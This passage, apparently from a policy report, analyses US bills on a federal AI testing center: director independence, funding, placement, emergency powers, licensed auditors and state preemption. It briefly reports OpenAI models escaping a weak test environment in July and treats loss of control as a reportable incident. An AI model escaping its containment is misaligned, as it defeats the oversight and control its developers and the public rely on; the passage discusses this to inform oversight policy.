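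| Expires | No date in the center's section | After 5 years | After 3 years |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would have made some difference in 2026. It would let the director publish any evaluation the director thinks appropriate, so to stop the reports, White House officials would have had to pressure someone with a legal right to publish them. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill does not protect the director from dismissal, so Burns could still have lost the job in four days. The secretary would have three months to appoint the first director but no deadline for filling a later vacancy, like the one Chris Fall left in July.

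Both House texts would also entitle the director to take part in any "interagency process" on AI policy that the White House convenes, and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Fall could have used the right to take part when officials wrote the August framework on pre-release review. It would probably not have got him into the discussions about Anthropic's Fable, because the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that there had been no interagency review. The right might not cover decisions that officials make in a day of phone calls, because they could say that they never convened a process.

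A confidentiality clause in the House bill might have mattered more. It would bar any government from using information that a developer gives the center to regulate the developer's related activity. If the Commerce Department had based its export controls on what Anthropic showed the center's testers, Anthropic could have challenged the controls under the clause. The department seems to have relied on Amazon's findings and a check by the National Security Agency, so the clause would not have protected Fable from the controls, but it would have assured later developers that they could safely be candid with the testers.

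The same clause forbids the center from publishing a developer's information without consent. An evaluation is the center's own work, but a developer could argue that any score for its unreleased model reveals information it supplied. Congress could prevent that argument by specifying that test results belong to the center.

### Authorising money and appropriating it

In the United States, an authorisation creates a programme and usually states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation, which Congress normally passes each year as a separate law, lets the agency spend the money. Different committees write the two kinds of law, and the appropriation need not match the authorisation. If Congress authorised $20 million for the center and appropriated $10 million, the center would have $10 million to spend.

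Congress can also appropriate money for an office it has never authorised, which is how the center gets its budget now. The headline figure in an authorisation bill therefore shows what the authorising committee would like the office to receive.

The House bill authorised $20 million because a House procedural rule set that limit for the bill when it was introduced, according to Transformer. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap of 15 on the technical experts the center could hire under special rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

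The Great American AI Act draft would give the center $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends on its institute, but the center would also have to use that money to license auditors and handle companies' reports. The draft's fees may be more valuable than the $100 million, because the center could charge auditors and large developers for its costs and spend the proceeds "without further appropriation". An appropriations committee that disliked the center could then cut its budget, but not to zero. However, the center would depend partly on money from the companies it tests, so the draft sensibly requires it to set the fees by a public rule and caps them at its costs.

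### The bills in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. The Senate does not appear to have acted on its bill since March, although its Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by 29 votes to none on 25 June.

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none had reached the House floor, though Obernolte thought the pieces could be reassembled for a vote in December. The draft's rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan was rewriting that bill and might go ahead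 without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in chambers that Democrats control.

### Where the center should sit

The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow the commerce secretary to study moving the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency within the department. The study would be optional, because the bill uses the word "may", though some accounts describe it as a requirement. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have also discussed the Departments of Energy, Defense and State as alternative locations.

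| Home | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement and standards; borrows weapons specialists | Open by habit; classified work with partners | Answers to NIST's director and the commerce secretary | Its department promotes American business |
| Separate agency in Commerce | Would have to build its own support | Up to the secretary | One superior fewer | The same, with less distance from the secretary |
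| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and supercomputers | Used to classified work | Answers to the energy secretary | Has computing agreements with AI companies |
| National Security Agency | Hacking and intelligence | Secret by default | Answers to defence and intelligence chiefs | May want to exploit the flaws it finds |
| Independent body | Would have to recruit | Congress could require publication | Strong on paper | Little, unless companies pay for it |

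Transformer points out that the Commerce Department's mission to create conditions for economic growth could conflict with testing for safety. Moving the institute from NIST to another part of the department would not solve this, because the secretary who promotes sales of American AI abroad would still be in charge. An earlier move would have helped when Fall resigned in 2026, because his job would not have passed to the head of NIST.

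The Energy Department is a better candidate. Ten of its laboratories already help with the center's classified tests, and it has the computers needed. But the companies it would test are also its partners, and its scientists know much more about weapons than about fraud or hijacked AI agents. The National Security Agency has the best hackers, but it has little incentive to publish its findings.

An independent body is attractive in principle, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. It cites *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If a president can dismiss the head of a nominally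 independent institute, he or she can stop its reports much as officials stopped the center's.

A move would also take a year or more of a small staff's time. Congress would probably achieve more by leaving the center in NIST and requiring it to publish its findings, with a short list of permitted reasons for withholding them. That requirement would have made the June halt unlawful regardless of which agency housed the center.

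### Powers to require tests or stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary, but not the center, issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to BillTrack50's summary. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to 10 years in prison, PolicyRisk reports.

In June the secretary stopped a model without such a law by adapting export controls. LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that the government was using doubtful powers designed for other purposes, with "no due process for the affected company", and called for legislation. A power designed for this purpose would at least give courts a standard to apply. The June draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than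 $1 billion in damage, through, for example, weapons development or an unsupervised cyberattack. If the FRONTIER Act uses a similar definition, Amazon's technique of asking Fable to read code and fix flaws would have been hard to fit within it. But the secretary could still have used export controls, unless Congress restricted those too.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

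Mandatory testing would have covered Meta, which did not sign a testing agreement. Evaluators inside the laboratories might also have noticed the weak test environment that OpenAI's models escaped from in July, when no release was near. Amodei's plan would not have settled who in the government decides what a bad result means, which was the main problem in June. A legal power to block makes that question more pressing, because a company that disagrees can no longer decline.

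### Licensing private auditors

Under the Great American AI Act draft, private firms would do most of the checking, and the center would check those firms. The draft would cover developers that had started training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $50 million the previous year, and it would count those with revenue above $500 million as large. Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the center.

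The auditor would see unredacted records and report to the center every six months. It would assess whether the company follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is good enough, which is more than the September accord requires of its auditors. The center could order extra audits, withdraw a licence, and refer cases to the attorney general. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft does not require a developer to adopt its auditor's recommendations, as Transformer notes, but the auditor must sign an opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate.

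If this system had already been running, the events of June might have unfolded more slowly and been better documented. An auditor who learned of the Amazon technique and judged that it invalidated an earlier finding would have had seven days to tell the center. Anthropic would then have had another seven days to reply, rather than the 90 minutes it says it had. The draft would also have required OpenAI to report the July escape within 15 days, because a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident even if the model is only for internal use. Customers would have learned little from the audits, because the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

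The draft's weak point is its definition of adequate protection as whatever ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model if only one of them expected it to cure diseases. The center would need to turn the definition into specific tests before it could tell a careful auditor from a generous one. It would have little time to do this, because the audits would start a year after enactment and the whole system would expire two years later.

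The developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal addresses this with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor could then fail a developer without losing the next contract. The clearinghouse could have assigned the audits that six companies promised in September, but a company that wanted a lenient auditor could decline to join. Congress could combine the two plans by making audits compulsory and letting the clearinghouse assign them.

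### State laws and federal preemption

Some US states have already passed binding rules. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to mandate annual independent audits, which will be required from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

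These state laws do not depend on the president's priorities, and anyone can read a safety plan that a company publishes for California. But a state cannot easily run classified tests or provide testers with a weapons physicist, and its laws would not have changed what the White House did with the center.

The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could keep laws on how people use AI and general laws on matters such as consumer protection. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the ban could cover all three frontier laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the ban would also cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks.

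This would strengthen some rules and weaken others. The draft would require audits twice as often as Illinois does, and they would probably start sooner. But developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as New York allows. They would have only 24 hours to tell the police about an imminent danger to life. The ban also seems to take effect at once, while developers would get a year to publish their plans and hire auditors, so neither the state nor the federal version of those duties would apply during that year.

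Supporters want one national standard in place of what Jay Obernolte's office calls a "patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress in June to remove the ban, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a much broader ten-year moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, which would remove the states' main objection but probably also make the bill much less attractive to industry.

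The preemption dispute is mostly a risk for the center. The center's own bill passed committee unanimously, while the draft that combined it with preemption stalled. Combining them again for a floor vote could help the center's bill become law or cause it to fail.

### Capture, cost, delay and candour

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large developers would certainly have the most influence over audit standards. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside auditing. Their agreement could mean that the idea is sound, or that the companies expect it to burden them little. But Sacks's charge applies at least as well to the present system, in which a few companies read a secret framework and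 can call the Treasury secretary. Public rules and assigned auditors would reduce those companies' advantage.

The bills use revenue thresholds to try to spare small developers. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only for companies with more than about $5 billion in revenue, by PolicyRisk's account, which leaves a handful. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had raised $2 billion and sold nothing would have no duties under the June draft, whatever models it had trained. The newer bill partly addresses this by also counting spending on AI development.

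Some proposals would delay releases much more than others. The draft would cause little delay, because its audits follow a fixed schedule and a developer could release a model the day it published the required report on the model's risks. Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would deliberately slow companies down. Compulsory tests before release would fall somewhere in between, depending on how early the developer hands over the model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports the opposite complaint from a safety group, that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

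The hardest objection to answer is that developers would become less candid. They now give the center versions of their models without safeguards and let their engineers discuss faults openly with its staff. If those staff could start a case that ended in a fine, a company's lawyers would want to attend every meeting and would advise against volunteering information. The developer would still hand over the model, but testers would have to find out for themselves which settings made it dangerous.

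American aviation partly separates voluntary reporting from enforcement. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. Congress could likewise leave voluntary testing with the center and give licensing and penalties to another office. The draft Great American AI Act would instead give the center a part in enforcement. It forbids any government to regulate companies using information they give the center, but it also tells the center to pass auditors' findings to the attorney general. An auditor seems to fall within the draft's definition of a protected company, so a developer's lawyers could argue that the ban prevents the center from passing those findings on. The FRONTIER Act makes an under secretary responsible for the auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's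 office, and requires auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This partly separates testing from punishment, but the testers would still work for the secretary, who can shut a model down.
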